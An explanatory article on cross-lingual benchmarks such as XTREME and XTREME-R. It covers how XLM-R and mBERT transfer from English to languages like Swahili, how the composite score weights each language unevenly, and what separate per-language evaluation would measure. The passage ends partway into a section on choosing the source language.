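# Cross-lingual benchmarks such as XTREME, and the case for evaluating language models separately in each language

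## What is a cross-lingual benchmark?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare systems. A cross-lingual benchmark contains such tests in many languages. Researchers use it to find out how well a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text, works in languages other than English. *XTREME* (2020), by Hu, Ruder and colleagues, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. It has nine tasks, covers 40 languages and averages the results into a single score.

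Cross-lingual benchmarks such as XTREME have drawn two complaints. The first is that models usually learn each task from English examples and are then tested in other languages, so a score in Swahili mixes the model's command of Swahili with its ability to transfer a skill from English. The second is that averaging scores across languages can hide a bad result for a language with little data.

### One model, from English to Swahili

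In natural language inference, for example, a system receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). The usual multilingual test is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018). One of its Swahili pairs means roughly "It is an automatic plastic weapon that fires bullets" and "It lasts longer than a metal weapon". The right answer is neutral, because the first sentence doesn't establish how long the weapon lasts.

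That Swahili pair was translated from English. Paid workers wrote 7,500 pairs in English, with one second sentence for each of the three labels, and professional translators put them into 14 other languages. Each translation has the same label as its English original. Translating keeps the content of the test nearly the same in every language, and it meant the team didn't have to train new workers for each one.

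The model in the example is XLM-R, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. Its first stage of training, pretraining, uses ordinary web text and needs no labels. The training program hides some of the words or word pieces and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to better predict the hidden ones. A multilingual model learns this way from many languages mixed together. XLM-R was trained on 100 languages, using one set of parameters and one vocabulary for all of them.

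The mixture was very uneven. English supplied 300.8 GiB of text and Swahili 1.6, a ratio of 188 to 1. To keep English from swamping the rest, the developers drew text from language $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{0.3}}{\sum_j p_j^{0.3}},$$

where $p_i$ is the language's share of all the sentences. If the sizes in GiB stand in for sentence counts, this brings the ratio of English to Swahili down to about 5 to 1. The price is repetition, because the model goes through the same small stock of Swahili many more times.

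After pretraining, the model can fill gaps in a sentence but has not been trained to do inference. It learns this through fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on 392,702 English sentence pairs, going through the set twice, and then tested it on 5,010 pairs in Swahili. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, with English as the source language. It is "zero-shot" because the model was trained on no labelled Swahili examples, although its pretraining did include Swahili text.

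It is not obvious that this should work, and the usual explanation is geometric. A model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. If English sentences and their Swahili translations have vectors that are close together, a classifier trained on the English vectors will also classify most of the Swahili ones correctly. XLM-R's pretraining used no translations, so any such closeness arose without explicit training for it.

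XLM-R labelled 88.7% of the English pairs correctly and 71.2% of the Swahili ones. mBERT, an older model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, scored 80.8% in English and 49.7% in Swahili. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so mBERT's Swahili result is only about 16 points above chance. XLM-R averaged 78.5% over the 14 languages other than English, which gives a transfer gap (the English score minus that average) of 10.2 points. For Swahili alone, the gap is 17.5 points.

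XLM-R's developers had measured 89.1% in English and 73.9% in Swahili. Their scores may differ from Hu and colleagues' partly because the developers selected the final model using labelled development examples from all 15 languages, while Hu and colleagues tuned on English only. Zero-shot results are sensitive to such choices, so a difference of two or three points between papers means little.

The percentages so far are accuracies. Other tasks need other measures, and three of them cover most of what follows:

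- Accuracy is the share of test items to which the model gives the right label.
- F1 combines precision $P$ (how much of the model's output is correct) with recall $R$ (how much of the correct material the output contains) as $2PR/(P+R)$.
- Exact match is the share of answers that agree completely with the reference answer.

If the reference answer is "Lake Victoria" and the model answers "Victoria", precision is 1, recall is 1/2, F1 is 2/3, and exact match is 0. The choice of measure can therefore greatly change a score. On XQuAD, one of XTREME's question-answering tests, XLM-R averaged 76.6 by F1 and 60.8 by exact match.

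### How unequal languages are

Some languages have far less data than Swahili. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of datasets in two large research catalogues to measure labelled data.

| Class | Name | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
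|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
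| 4 | Underdogs | A great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch |
| 5 | Winners | A great deal of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages. Pretraining on unlabelled text, which greatly helped the languages in class 3, does little for those in class 0 because hardly any text is available in them.

A low-resource language here means one with little digital text or labelled data, however many speakers it has. But when Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers that use the term for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, they found no agreed definition. Some authors meant a lack of data, and others a lack of software, trained researchers or speakers.

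The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data exists in it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500; the two catalogues listed 69 datasets for Dutch and 2 for Somali. The web text used to train XLM-R also included 29.3 GiB of Dutch but only 0.4 GiB of Somali.

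In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for about 30% of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale). Breton (some 200,000 speakers) has as many models as Igbo (about 31 million). Money and institutions explain some of the rest. Occhini and colleagues point to the European Union's support for minority languages. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) found a moderate correlation (0.56) between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the economic output of its speakers.

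The six classes have weaknesses. When Ranathunga and de Silva added the datasets on Hugging Face to the count, 87 languages changed class, nearly all of them upwards; Azerbaijani went from class 1 to class 4. Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is in Google Translate, shares class 1 with Gorontalo, which has 1 million speakers and is not. Wikipedia can also be a misleading measure of how much text a language has. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3, but a program generated most of its Wikipedia articles. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) treats the amount of text in a web crawl as a better measure of a language's resources.

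The classes still work as a rough ordering, though. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) built a continuous index of resources for 8,168 languages and compared it with the older scheme. In 96.2% of pairs of languages from different classes, the language from the higher class also scores higher on the index. Scores vary widely within a class, above all in class 0, where they range from 0 to 60 out of 100.

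Benchmarks reproduce the inequality because they also need labelled data. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 multilingual datasets from 2015 to 2021. The median task covered 11 languages, at a time when the common models supported about 100. Swahili appeared in 5 of the 18 datasets, more than any other language of class 2 or lower. Massoud and Ahmadi later examined nine broad multilingual benchmarks and found that only 210 languages appear in at least one. These benchmarks cannot be used to check a developer's claim to support any of the other 7,958.

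### Two meanings of "evaluating each language separately"

People who want separate evaluation for each language may be asking for either of two quite different things.

Per-language training means training a separate model from scratch in each language and testing it in that language. The Swahili model, for example, is trained only on Swahili text. This tests whether a learning method, meaning the design of the network and the way it is trained, works as well for Swahili as for English when the training material is comparable. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, proposes this kind of evaluation because people can learn any language without learning English first. Linzen calls transfer from English "an important, but distinct, research direction".

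Per-language reporting means publishing one finished multilingual model's score in each language, as well as or instead of an average. It involves no new training. The aim is to find out how well that model works for someone who writes to it in Swahili, for example. Hu and colleagues did this in their appendix, which lists the XNLI score for every language beside the average.

The XLM-R paper reports figures of both kinds, for smaller models than XLM-R itself. A model pretrained only on Swahili reached 70.8% on the Swahili inference test. A model pretrained on seven languages and fine-tuned on English reached 71.2%. The numbers are almost the same, but they support different conclusions. The 71.2% describes one multilingual model, and a developer considering that model for use in Kenya can take it more or less at face value. The 70.8% can be compared with the English-only model's 86.7%, but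 the gap does not necessarily mean that the method suits English better than Swahili.

The English model learned from up to 60 GiB of text and the Swahili model from 1.6 GiB. The amount of text matters within Swahili too, where the same method reached only 60.1% when the team replaced web text with the much smaller Swahili Wikipedia. Until the training texts are comparable, a gap between two separately trained models reflects the data at least as much as the method.

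Confusing the two kinds of evaluation leads to mistakes. A multilingual model may score poorly in Swahili simply because it was trained on too little Swahili text, so the score does not show that its architecture is biased towards English. Likewise, finding that a method learns Swahili and English equally well from equal data does not establish whether a given product, trained on very unequal data, is useful in Swahili.

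In-language training, such as fine-tuning a multilingual model on labelled Swahili examples, is an intermediate case. It removes the transfer from English at the fine-tuning stage, but the pretraining is still multilingual, so it is not per-language training in Linzen's sense.

### From fine-tuning to prompting

XTREME dates from a period, roughly 2019 to 2022, when the standard multilingual model was an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors and needs fine-tuning before it can do any particular task. Most evaluation has since moved to general models, which take an instruction in ordinary words (a prompt) and write out an answer, with no separate fine-tuning for each task. In Massoud and Ahmadi's inventory, XLM-R has at most 550 million parameters, while PaLM, a general model from 2023, has up to 540 billion. Researchers still build encoders, and the same inventory lists one from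 2026 that covers 1,833 languages. With a general model, however, the tester no longer controls what the model learned from. The instruction and the question can both be in Swahili, but unless the developer publishes the training data, nobody outside can tell whether it included labelled Swahili examples of the task. So "zero-shot" now usually means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. Researchers still use the six language classes of 2020 to study inequality between languages. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), for example, groups its languages by these classes in a study of fact-checking by general models.

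## How is XTREME's single score put together?

A model's XTREME score is the mean of its scores on nine tasks, and each task score is the mean over the languages in that task. The tasks cover between four and 40 languages, so some languages count far more than others.

### Nine tasks in four groups

Hu and colleagues built XTREME from existing datasets. They looked for tasks on which models still did worse than people, and for a mix that would test both single words and whole sentences. They preferred datasets that covered many languages, and required licences that allowed research use and redistribution. Training on any one task had to take less than a day on a single GPU, so that groups with little money could take part.

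The remaining principle was that each language had to have enough ordinary text for a model to learn from in pretraining. This is a sensible condition for a test of pretrained models, but it effectively excludes the languages in the lowest of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, which have almost no digital text.

| Group | Task | What the model does | Languages averaged | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
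| Sentence pairs | XNLI | Decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 15 | Translated |
| Sentence pairs | PAWS-X | Decides whether two sentences mean the same | 7 | Translated |
| Word labelling | POS | Labels each word as a noun, verb and so on | 33 | Annotated independently |
| Word labelling | NER | Finds the names of people, places and organisations | 40 | Annotated independently |
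| Question answering | XQuAD | Marks the answer to a question in a paragraph | 11 | Translated |
| Question answering | MLQA | The same | 7 | Translated |
| Question answering | TyDiQA-GoldP | The same | 9 | Annotated independently |
| Retrieval | BUCC | Finds translations of sentences in a large collection | 4 | Pairs with English |
| Retrieval | Tatoeba | Finds the translation of a sentence among up to 1,000 | 36 | Pairs with English |

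Seven of the tasks require fine-tuning the model, using only English examples. TyDiQA-GoldP has just 3,696 of these, about one hundredth as many as XNLI. The two retrieval tasks use the pretrained model without fine-tuning and match each sentence to the one in the other language whose vector points in the most similar direction.

The labels in the last column cover quite different procedures. For XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD, professional translators worked from English test items. The passages in MLQA are native text, found by searching Wikipedia for sentences in other languages that matched English ones. Workers wrote the questions in English, and only these were translated.

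The independently annotated tests also differ. The people who wrote the questions for TyDiQA-GoldP had not seen the answers, so their questions share fewer words with the passages than XQuAD's or MLQA's questions do, and a model gains less by matching words. The part-of-speech data come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical labels. Its test sets range from 47 sentences to 20,436, but each language's result counts the same in the task average. For NER, the only task that covers all 40 languages, a program produced the labels from Wikipedia's links and a database of entities, and a model that gets a name right is marked down if the label is wrong.

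### Forty languages

Hu and colleagues began with the 100 Wikipedias with the most articles in December 2019, using the number of articles as a stand-in for the amount of text online. They first took every language that appeared in at least three of their datasets, which gave 19, mostly Indo-European or major world languages. They then added 21 that appeared in at least one dataset, to bring in less represented families, and tried to have at least two languages from each family.

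XTREME's 40 languages cover 12 language families, plus Basque and Korean, which the benchmark treats as isolates (languages without known relatives). Vietnamese, Georgian and Thai are each the only member of their family in the benchmark. Yoruba has the smallest Wikipedia of the 40, with about 30,000 articles, compared with nearly 6 million for English.

A language counts as covered if it has test data for at least one task. Nineteen of the 40 appear only in POS, NER or Tatoeba, so the composite does not test inference, paraphrase or question answering in them. The 19 include Dutch, Italian and Portuguese as well as Yoruba, Burmese and Javanese. Hu and colleagues produced machine-translated versions of XNLI and XQuAD for all 40 languages, but they use these for analysis and leave them out of the composite.

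### The arithmetic

Let $s_{t,\ell}$ be a model's score on task $t$ in language $\ell$, and let $n_t$ be the number of languages in that task. The composite score is

$$C = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{\ell \in t} s_{t,\ell}\right).$$

The three question-answering tasks have two measures each, F1 and exact match, and need one more step. For XLM-R, the averages over languages are 76.6 and 60.8 on XQuAD, 71.6 and 53.2 on MLQA, and 65.1 and 45.0 on TyDiQA-GoldP. Taking the mean of each pair gives 68.7, 62.4 and 55.05. With the other six task scores, in the order of the table above, this gives

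$$\frac{79.2 + 86.4 + 73.8 + 65.4 + 68.7 + 62.4 + 55.05 + 66.0 + 57.3}{9} = 68.25.$$

Hu and colleagues report 68.2 for XLM-R, and the same rule reproduces their composites for the other three baseline models. XLM-R's composite would be 71.3 if question answering were scored by F1 alone, and 65.2 if it were scored by exact match alone.

XTREME tests transfer from English to other languages, but the score for each of the seven fine-tuned tasks includes the model's result on the English test. Without the English results, XLM-R's composite score would be about 0.9 points lower. The effect is largest on MLQA, where English is one of only seven languages and XLM-R scores much higher on it than on the rest.

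A more basic problem is that the nine numbers measure different things. Melvin Johnson and Sebastian Ruder of the XTREME team warned when they announced the benchmark that scores are not directly comparable across tasks. A point of accuracy on XNLI, where guessing gives 33%, is not equivalent to a point of exact match on MLQA, but the plain mean counts them the same. Because the resulting 68.2 is not a percentage of anything, it is best read as a convention for ranking models tested on the same tasks.

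The public leaderboard follows the same convention for models. To enter, a team sends its predictions for every task and language to the organisers, who score them against the correct labels; Google removes those labels from the test data that teams download. Google Research then lists a total and an average for each of the four groups. For VECO 2.0, a model from Alibaba, the group averages are 90.8 for sentence pairs, 84.6 for word labelling, 77.2 for question answering and 94.9 for retrieval. Weighting each group by its number of tasks gives

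$$\frac{2(90.8) + 2(84.6) + 3(77.2) + 2(94.9)}{9} = 85.8,$$

which is the listed total. If the four groups counted equally, it would be 86.9. Every other model with results in all four groups fits the nine-task rule, to within rounding.

Incomplete entries get low totals even when the results they include are good. mT5, a large model from Google, scores 89.8 for sentence pairs and 73.6 for question answering but has no results in the other two groups. Its listed total is 40.9, which matches counting the missing groups as zero and dividing by four. It therefore ranks next to last, below XLM-R, which has a total of 68.2 but scores lower in both groups that mT5 entered.

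The human score of 93.3 is also calculated differently, as the equal mean of three group scores (95.1, 97.0 and 87.8), because there is no human estimate for retrieval. NER has no human estimate either. Several of the estimates come from people working on the English datasets, so the score does not measure how well speakers of the 40 languages would do.

This distorts the reported gap between people and machines. The leaderboard puts XLM-R 25 points below human performance, but the gap is about 19 points (91.8 for people, 72.6 for XLM-R) on the six tasks that have a human estimate, averaged task by task and using only F1 for TyDiQA-GoldP. The leaderboard understates the gap for VECO 2.0, which it puts 7.5 points below people. The gap is about 9 points without the model's excellent retrieval score and with the three remaining groups weighted equally, as in the human figure.

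### How much each language counts

Each task makes up one ninth of the composite, and the languages in a task share that ninth equally. A language's weight is the sum of its shares:

$$w(\ell) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t \ni \ell}\frac{1}{n_t}.$$

The sum runs over the tasks that include the language. A language's weight is the number of points the composite rises if the model's score in that language rises by one point on each of those tasks. The weights of all 40 languages add up to 1, so equal weighting would give each language 1/40, or 2.5%.

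German is in every task except TyDiQA-GoldP. Its weight is

$$w(\text{German}) = \frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{1}{15}+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{33}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{36}\right) \approx 8.6\%.$$

Yoruba has scores only in POS and NER:

$$w(\text{Yoruba}) = \frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{1}{33}+\frac{1}{40}\right) \approx 0.6\%.$$

German therefore counts 14 times as much as Yoruba. The largest term in the German sum, 1/4, comes from BUCC, which pairs English with German, French, Russian and Chinese. Hu and colleagues list five languages for BUCC, but they average four results, one for each pair. BUCC's German retrieval test alone makes up 2.8% of the composite, more than four times Yoruba's total weight.

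These figures depend on a few counting choices. Dividing BUCC's share among five languages instead of four would lower German's weight to 8.1%. Giving English half the credit for every retrieval pair, since a match requires good vectors for both sentences, would lower German to 7.1% and raise English from 6.8% to 17.9%. Hu and colleagues count only one dataset for Yoruba, although they report scores for it on two; with NER alone, its weight would be 0.3%. German's weight remains far above Yoruba's under any of these choices.

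| Language | Tasks with a score | Weight in the composite |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8 | 8.6% |
| Mandarin | 8 | 8.6% |
| English (retrieval not counted) | 7 | 6.8% |
| Russian | 7 | 6.7% |
| French | 6 | 6.0% |
| Spanish | 7 | 5.8% |
| Swahili | 4 | 2.6% |
| Dutch | 3 | 0.9% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.6% |
| Burmese | 1 | 0.3% |

The top six languages in the table make up 43% of the composite. The 19 languages that appear only in POS, NER or Tatoeba, nearly half of the 40, make up 15%. Some languages with plenty of data also have low weights. Dutch has one of the largest Wikipedias but counts about a third as much as Swahili, because Swahili is in XNLI and TyDiQA-GoldP and Dutch is not. A language's weight depends on which datasets include it, and datasets with fewer languages give each one more weight. French is in fewer tasks than Spanish but weighs slightly more because it is in BUCC.

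The weights are large enough to affect how one reads the leaderboard. In 2022 Microsoft announced that its model T-ULRv6 had taken first place on XTREME, half a point ahead of the next model. A model can gain half a point by improving 5.8 points on every German test. To gain as much from Yoruba alone, it would have to improve 81 points on each of the two Yoruba tests. XLM-R scores 33.6 on Yoruba NER, so even a perfect score on that test would be a gain of only 66.4 points.

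Failing a task in one language also has little effect on the composite. XLM-R's F1 on Thai NER is 1.3, so it identifies almost none of the names correctly. Raising that to 65, about the model's average for the task, would add less than 0.2 points to the composite.

The imbalance comes from uneven data rather than a mistake in the formula, and any single score would reflect it somehow. The datasets needed to cover every language equally did not exist, and averaging over tasks at least keeps NER, with its 40 languages and automatic labels, from dominating the result. Averaging each language's scores first and then averaging over the 40 languages would give Burmese's score on one automatically labelled NER test the same weight as German's average over eight tasks, a fortieth of the composite.

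### Where the gains came from

*XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) reports that scores on the XTREME leaderboard rose from 55.8 to 81.4 by April 2021. The 55.8 was the score of XLM, an older relative of XLM-R and the weakest baseline. XLM-R had already scored 68.2 at the start, so the best score rose by about 13 points in a year.

Much of the improvement was in retrieval, where scores rose from 47.7 for mBERT to 92.7 for VECO, an earlier version of Alibaba's model. ERNIE-M, which Baidu submitted in January 2021, has a composite score of 80.9, which is 12.7 points higher than XLM-R's. Based on the leaderboard's group averages, the two retrieval tasks, out of nine tasks in total, account for 6.7 points of that gain, or more than half. Question answering accounts for 3.3, word labelling for 1.5 and sentence pairs for 1.1.

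Retrieval was easier to improve because XLM-R and mBERT had never been trained to do it. Both were trained mainly to fill gaps in sentences, and Ruder and colleagues found that vectors learned this way are of limited use for matching whole sentences across languages. Retrieval scores also depend heavily on how researchers extract a sentence's vector. mBERT scored 3.9 on the German part of BUCC when Hu and colleagues used the vector for the first position in its last layer, and 64.3 when they averaged the word vectors from the eighth of its twelve layers.

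Later teams added translated sentence pairs to pretraining, with objectives that give translations similar representations. This is close to what the retrieval tasks test, and Ruder and colleagues found that it did little for the other tasks. Even fine-tuning on English alone can raise retrieval scores. XLM-R scored 57.3 on Tatoeba without fine-tuning and 77.3 after they fine-tuned it on English question answering, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of languages. A 20-point increase on one task adds 2.2 points to XTREME's composite. A reader who saw only the composite could easily mistake this for a broad advance in multilingual ability.

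A higher place on the XTREME leaderboard may also reflect more data or a better translation system, not just a better model. Teams may pretrain on any amount or type of text and are asked only to describe it. Most of the leading systems in 2021 were also fine-tuned on machine translations of the English training examples, so their scores are not strictly zero-shot.

### XTREME-R and other successors

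Ruder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on XTREME, responded with a harder benchmark. XTREME-R drops PAWS-X and BUCC, where little room for improvement remained and the languages were few. It adds three tasks, for a total of ten:

- XCOPA tests common sense about causes and effects in 11 languages. The model reads a sentence and chooses which of two others is its more plausible cause or effect.
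- LAReQA tests retrieval of answers from a pool that mixes 11 languages. A model must rank every correct answer above every wrong one, whatever language it is in.
- Mewsli-X gives the model a name in a news text and asks for the matching description among a million candidates in 50 languages.

The mixed pools make retrieval harder because a model can no longer rely on all the candidates being in one language. XLM-R scores 40.7 out of 100 on LAReQA and 45.7 on Mewsli-X.

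The benchmark also grows to 50 languages, adding Wolof, Cusco Quechua, Haitian Creole, Gujarati, Punjabi, Azerbaijani, Lithuanian, Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian. Some of these have very little test data. Wolof, for instance, is in only one of the ten tasks.

Ruder and colleagues wanted to move away from a single number, so they built two tools. The first, MultiCheckList, generates simple questions from templates in 50 languages. One English item gives the sentence "Ben is smaller than Frank" and asks who is less small. Translating the templates and the words that fill them cost only $4,360, because translators had about 550 words to translate for most languages. A program then used the translations to produce 200 test cases for each language and type of question.

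The results are much more uneven than the composite score suggests. Averaged over six types of question, XLM-R fails 24% of the tests in English, 83% in Swahili and 99.9% in Yoruba. Its failure rate also varies by type of question within a language. In Basque, it gets every comparison wrong but confuses a person's job with their nationality in only 17.5% of cases. Some errors may come from the templates, which can produce unnatural sentences when filled in (Ruder and colleagues give a Japanese example), but this could hardly explain a failure rate near 100% across all six types.

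The second tool, ExplainaBoard, groups the test items by features such as answer length and shows a model's score for each group. ERNIE-M, one of the leading systems at the time, scores more than 40 points lower on long Greek answers than on short ones. It is much better than XLM-R overall, but XLM-R does better on English questions with long answers. Ruder and colleagues also planned separate leaderboards for individual tasks and languages, and asked teams to report the size of their models and the amount of training data.

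XTREME-R still has a composite score, but its published averages fit an equal mean of four task groups, whereas XTREME takes an equal mean of tasks. Under this rule, German's weight falls to about 5.1%, mainly because XTREME-R drops BUCC and PAWS-X. Yoruba's weight stays at about 0.6% because the language is still only in POS and NER.

On the new composite, XLM-R scores 65.3 and the much larger mT5 scores 64.6, although mT5 is better on both sentence tasks, on NER and on all three question-answering tasks. mT5 has a lower average because of its retrieval scores. Ruder and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune it for LAReQA and Mewsli-X, so they used vectors from a model that they had not trained for those tasks, and they note that its results there are not directly comparable. Without retrieval, mT5 leads by about five points. The ranking of the two models thus depends on a limit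 of the experiment, which readers can see in the table of results but not in the average.

XGLUE, which Liang and colleagues published in 2020, also tests transfer across languages, but it includes tasks in which the model has to write text. It covers fewer languages than XTREME, and they are more alike. Ruder and colleagues scored benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how widely their languages vary in grammar and other features. XGLUE scored 0.35, XTREME 0.43 and XTREME-R 0.42, so the ten languages added in XTREME-R did not make the set more varied by this measure.

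*XTREME-UP* (2023) departs further from the original by concentrating on under-represented languages and on tasks that matter to their speakers, and by assuming that data are scarce. XTREME chose languages partly because they had enough text and existing datasets, so languages such as Yoruba contributed little to its score. *XTREME-UP* also includes images and audio, though researchers can still use it with text-only models.

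As of October 2025, the newest and highest entry on the original leaderboard was VECO 2.0, from March 2023, with a score of 85.8. The leaderboard therefore has no scores for the general models that most people now use. The benchmark's code was last changed in January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

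## What does a score reached by transfer from English measure?

After fine-tuning on English, XLM-R scores 71.2% on natural language inference in Swahili. That score depends on four things: how well the model knows Swahili, how closely its Swahili vectors align with its English ones, how well English works as the training language for the task, and which version of the model the researchers chose to test. Any of these can cause a low score. Several teams have tried to separate them by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

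### The same model with training data in each language

Three of XTREME's tasks have labelled training data in languages other than English. Hu and colleagues used these data to fine-tune mBERT separately in each language and compared the results with zero-shot transfer.

| mBERT's fine-tuning data | POS (F1) | NER (F1) | TyDiQA-GoldP (F1) | TyDiQA-GoldP (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only (zero-shot) | 71.5 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 43.9 |
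| 1,000 examples in the tested language | 87.6 | 77.9 | 58.7 | 46.5 |
| All examples in the tested language | 89.8 | 88.3 | 74.5 | 62.7 |
| All languages' examples together | 91.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 68.0 |

Every row starts from the same pretrained model, so what it learned about the languages before fine-tuning is the same too. Yet in-language training adds 18 points on part-of-speech tagging, 26 on recognising names and 15 on question answering (by F1). Some of the gain on names may be superficial, because in-language training also fits the model to the quirks of the program that labelled the data.

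Training on 1,000 in-language examples does about as well as training on the full data for part-of-speech tagging, but scores 10 points lower for named-entity recognition. Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the smaller set does about as well on both tasks. They also find that zero-shot transfer beats 1,000 in-language examples on question answering, though it does so only on F1 and scores lower on exact match.

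XTREME's transfer gap measures how much lower a model scores in other languages than in English. Over the sentence-pair and question-answering tasks, the gap averages 21.1 points for mBERT and 14.3 for XLM-R, with question answering scored by exact match. XLM-R improves less on mBERT in word labelling, where the gap falls from 25.5 to 24.3 points for part-of-speech tagging and from 23.6 to 19.8 for named-entity recognition.

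It is tempting to read the gap as the amount by which a model is worse at other languages. But it has two parts. Let $E_{S\to T}$ be the score in language $T$ after fine-tuning in language $S$. Then for any one language

$$E_{en\to en}-E_{en\to T} = (E_{en\to en}-E_{T\to T}) + (E_{T\to T}-E_{en\to T}).$$

The first bracket is the difference in score that remains when each language has its own training data. The second is the drop in score from training in English instead.

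XTREME's figures can be used to estimate how much of mBERT's gap between English and other languages comes from training only in English. For named-entity recognition, the 40-language average and the gap imply an English score of $62.2 + \frac{39}{40}(23.6) \approx 85.2$. With in-language training, the average over all languages is 88.3, above the English score, so the entire gap comes from training in English. On TyDiQA-GoldP, the English exact-match score is 63.6 and the in-language average is 62.7, so nearly all of that gap disappears as well. On part-of-speech tagging, six or seven points of the 25.5-point gap remain. These estimates are rough because, as Hu and colleagues warn, the tasks have different test items in each language.

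In XTREME-R, Ruder and colleagues also attribute part of the remaining gap between English and other languages to the setup, because fine-tuning on English favours the model's English representations. They note that models trained on data in each language perform more evenly across languages.

### Knowledge of a language and alignment with English

A few labelled examples in the target language can show whether a model lacks knowledge of that language or only the connection between it and English. In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT on English and then on a small number of examples from each target language. The scores below are averages over the target languages. Parsing here means finding which word each word depends on grammatically.

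| Task | Zero-shot | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 53.0 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| POS | 67.2 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| NER | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| XNLI | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |

For the first three tasks, the team froze the pretrained network and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the ten Korean sentences cannot have taught the network any Korean. Its vectors already contained the grammatical information, but a classifier trained on English vectors could not extract it. For part-of-speech tagging, mBERT reached 87.1 with 100 sentences in the target language, with or without prior training on the English examples.

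In a related result, XTREME reports that mBERT's accuracy on a sequence of three part-of-speech tags averages 50.6% in languages other than English when the sequence also occurs in the English training data, and 12.1% when it doesn't. (The English figures are 90.3% and 63.0%.) So a classifier trained on English still depends on English word order when it tags other languages. Similarly, mBERT gets 96.3% of names in Swahili text right if they appear in the English training data and 66.6% if they don't.

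On inference, by contrast, a thousand target-language pairs add only 2.2 points, and they are nearly useless without the English examples, since mBERT trained on those pairs alone scores 40.2. The amount of pretraining text seems to matter more here. mBERT's zero-shot scores correlate with the size of the target language's Wikipedia at 0.77 on XNLI and 0.89 on XQuAD, but at only 0.47 on part-of-speech tagging, where they correlate at 0.90 with similarity to English syntax. However, Lauscher and colleagues had only 10 to 14 target languages per task, and languages that resemble English also tend to have more text, so these correlations can't fully separate the two causes.

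Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, avoided this problem by building artificial languages. They took about 100 million word pieces of Wikipedia text in each of English, French, Arabic and Hindi, and made altered copies. They reversed every sentence in one copy, shuffled the words in another, imitated the syntax of a different language in a third, and replaced every word piece with a new symbol in a fourth. They pretrained a small model on an original and one altered copy together. Then they fine-tuned it either on labelled examples in the original language (zero-shot) or on the same examples in altered form (a supervised upper bound), and tested both versions on the altered language. Since the pretrained model and the content of the examples are the same, the difference between the two scores measures how much performance is lost in transfer.

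When only the symbols were new, zero-shot scores stayed within two points of the upper bound on all four tasks. Reversing the sentences lowered scores by 10.2 points on inference, 30.2 on part-of-speech tagging and 49.1 on names. Making both changes at once was far worse than either alone, and for English part-of-speech tagging it added more than 40 points to the loss from reversal.

The team also measured alignment directly, as the share of word pieces whose nearest neighbour among the other language's vectors is their exact counterpart. This share had a rank correlation of 0.94, across a handful of model variants, with how close zero-shot inference came to the upper bound. When the altered language's pretraining text came from the web instead of Wikipedia, the shortfall on names grew by 17 points. Real languages differ in many ways at once, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over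 to Swahili, but the results show that transfer can fail badly in a language the model has learned well.

### Is English the best source?

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that English is not generally the best source language, but they chose it because many tasks have training data only in English. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (Turc, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared source languages by fine-tuning mBERT and mT5-Base (a smaller version of mT5) on each of XNLI's 15 languages in turn. All the non-English training sets were machine translations of the English one, so every source language had the same content.

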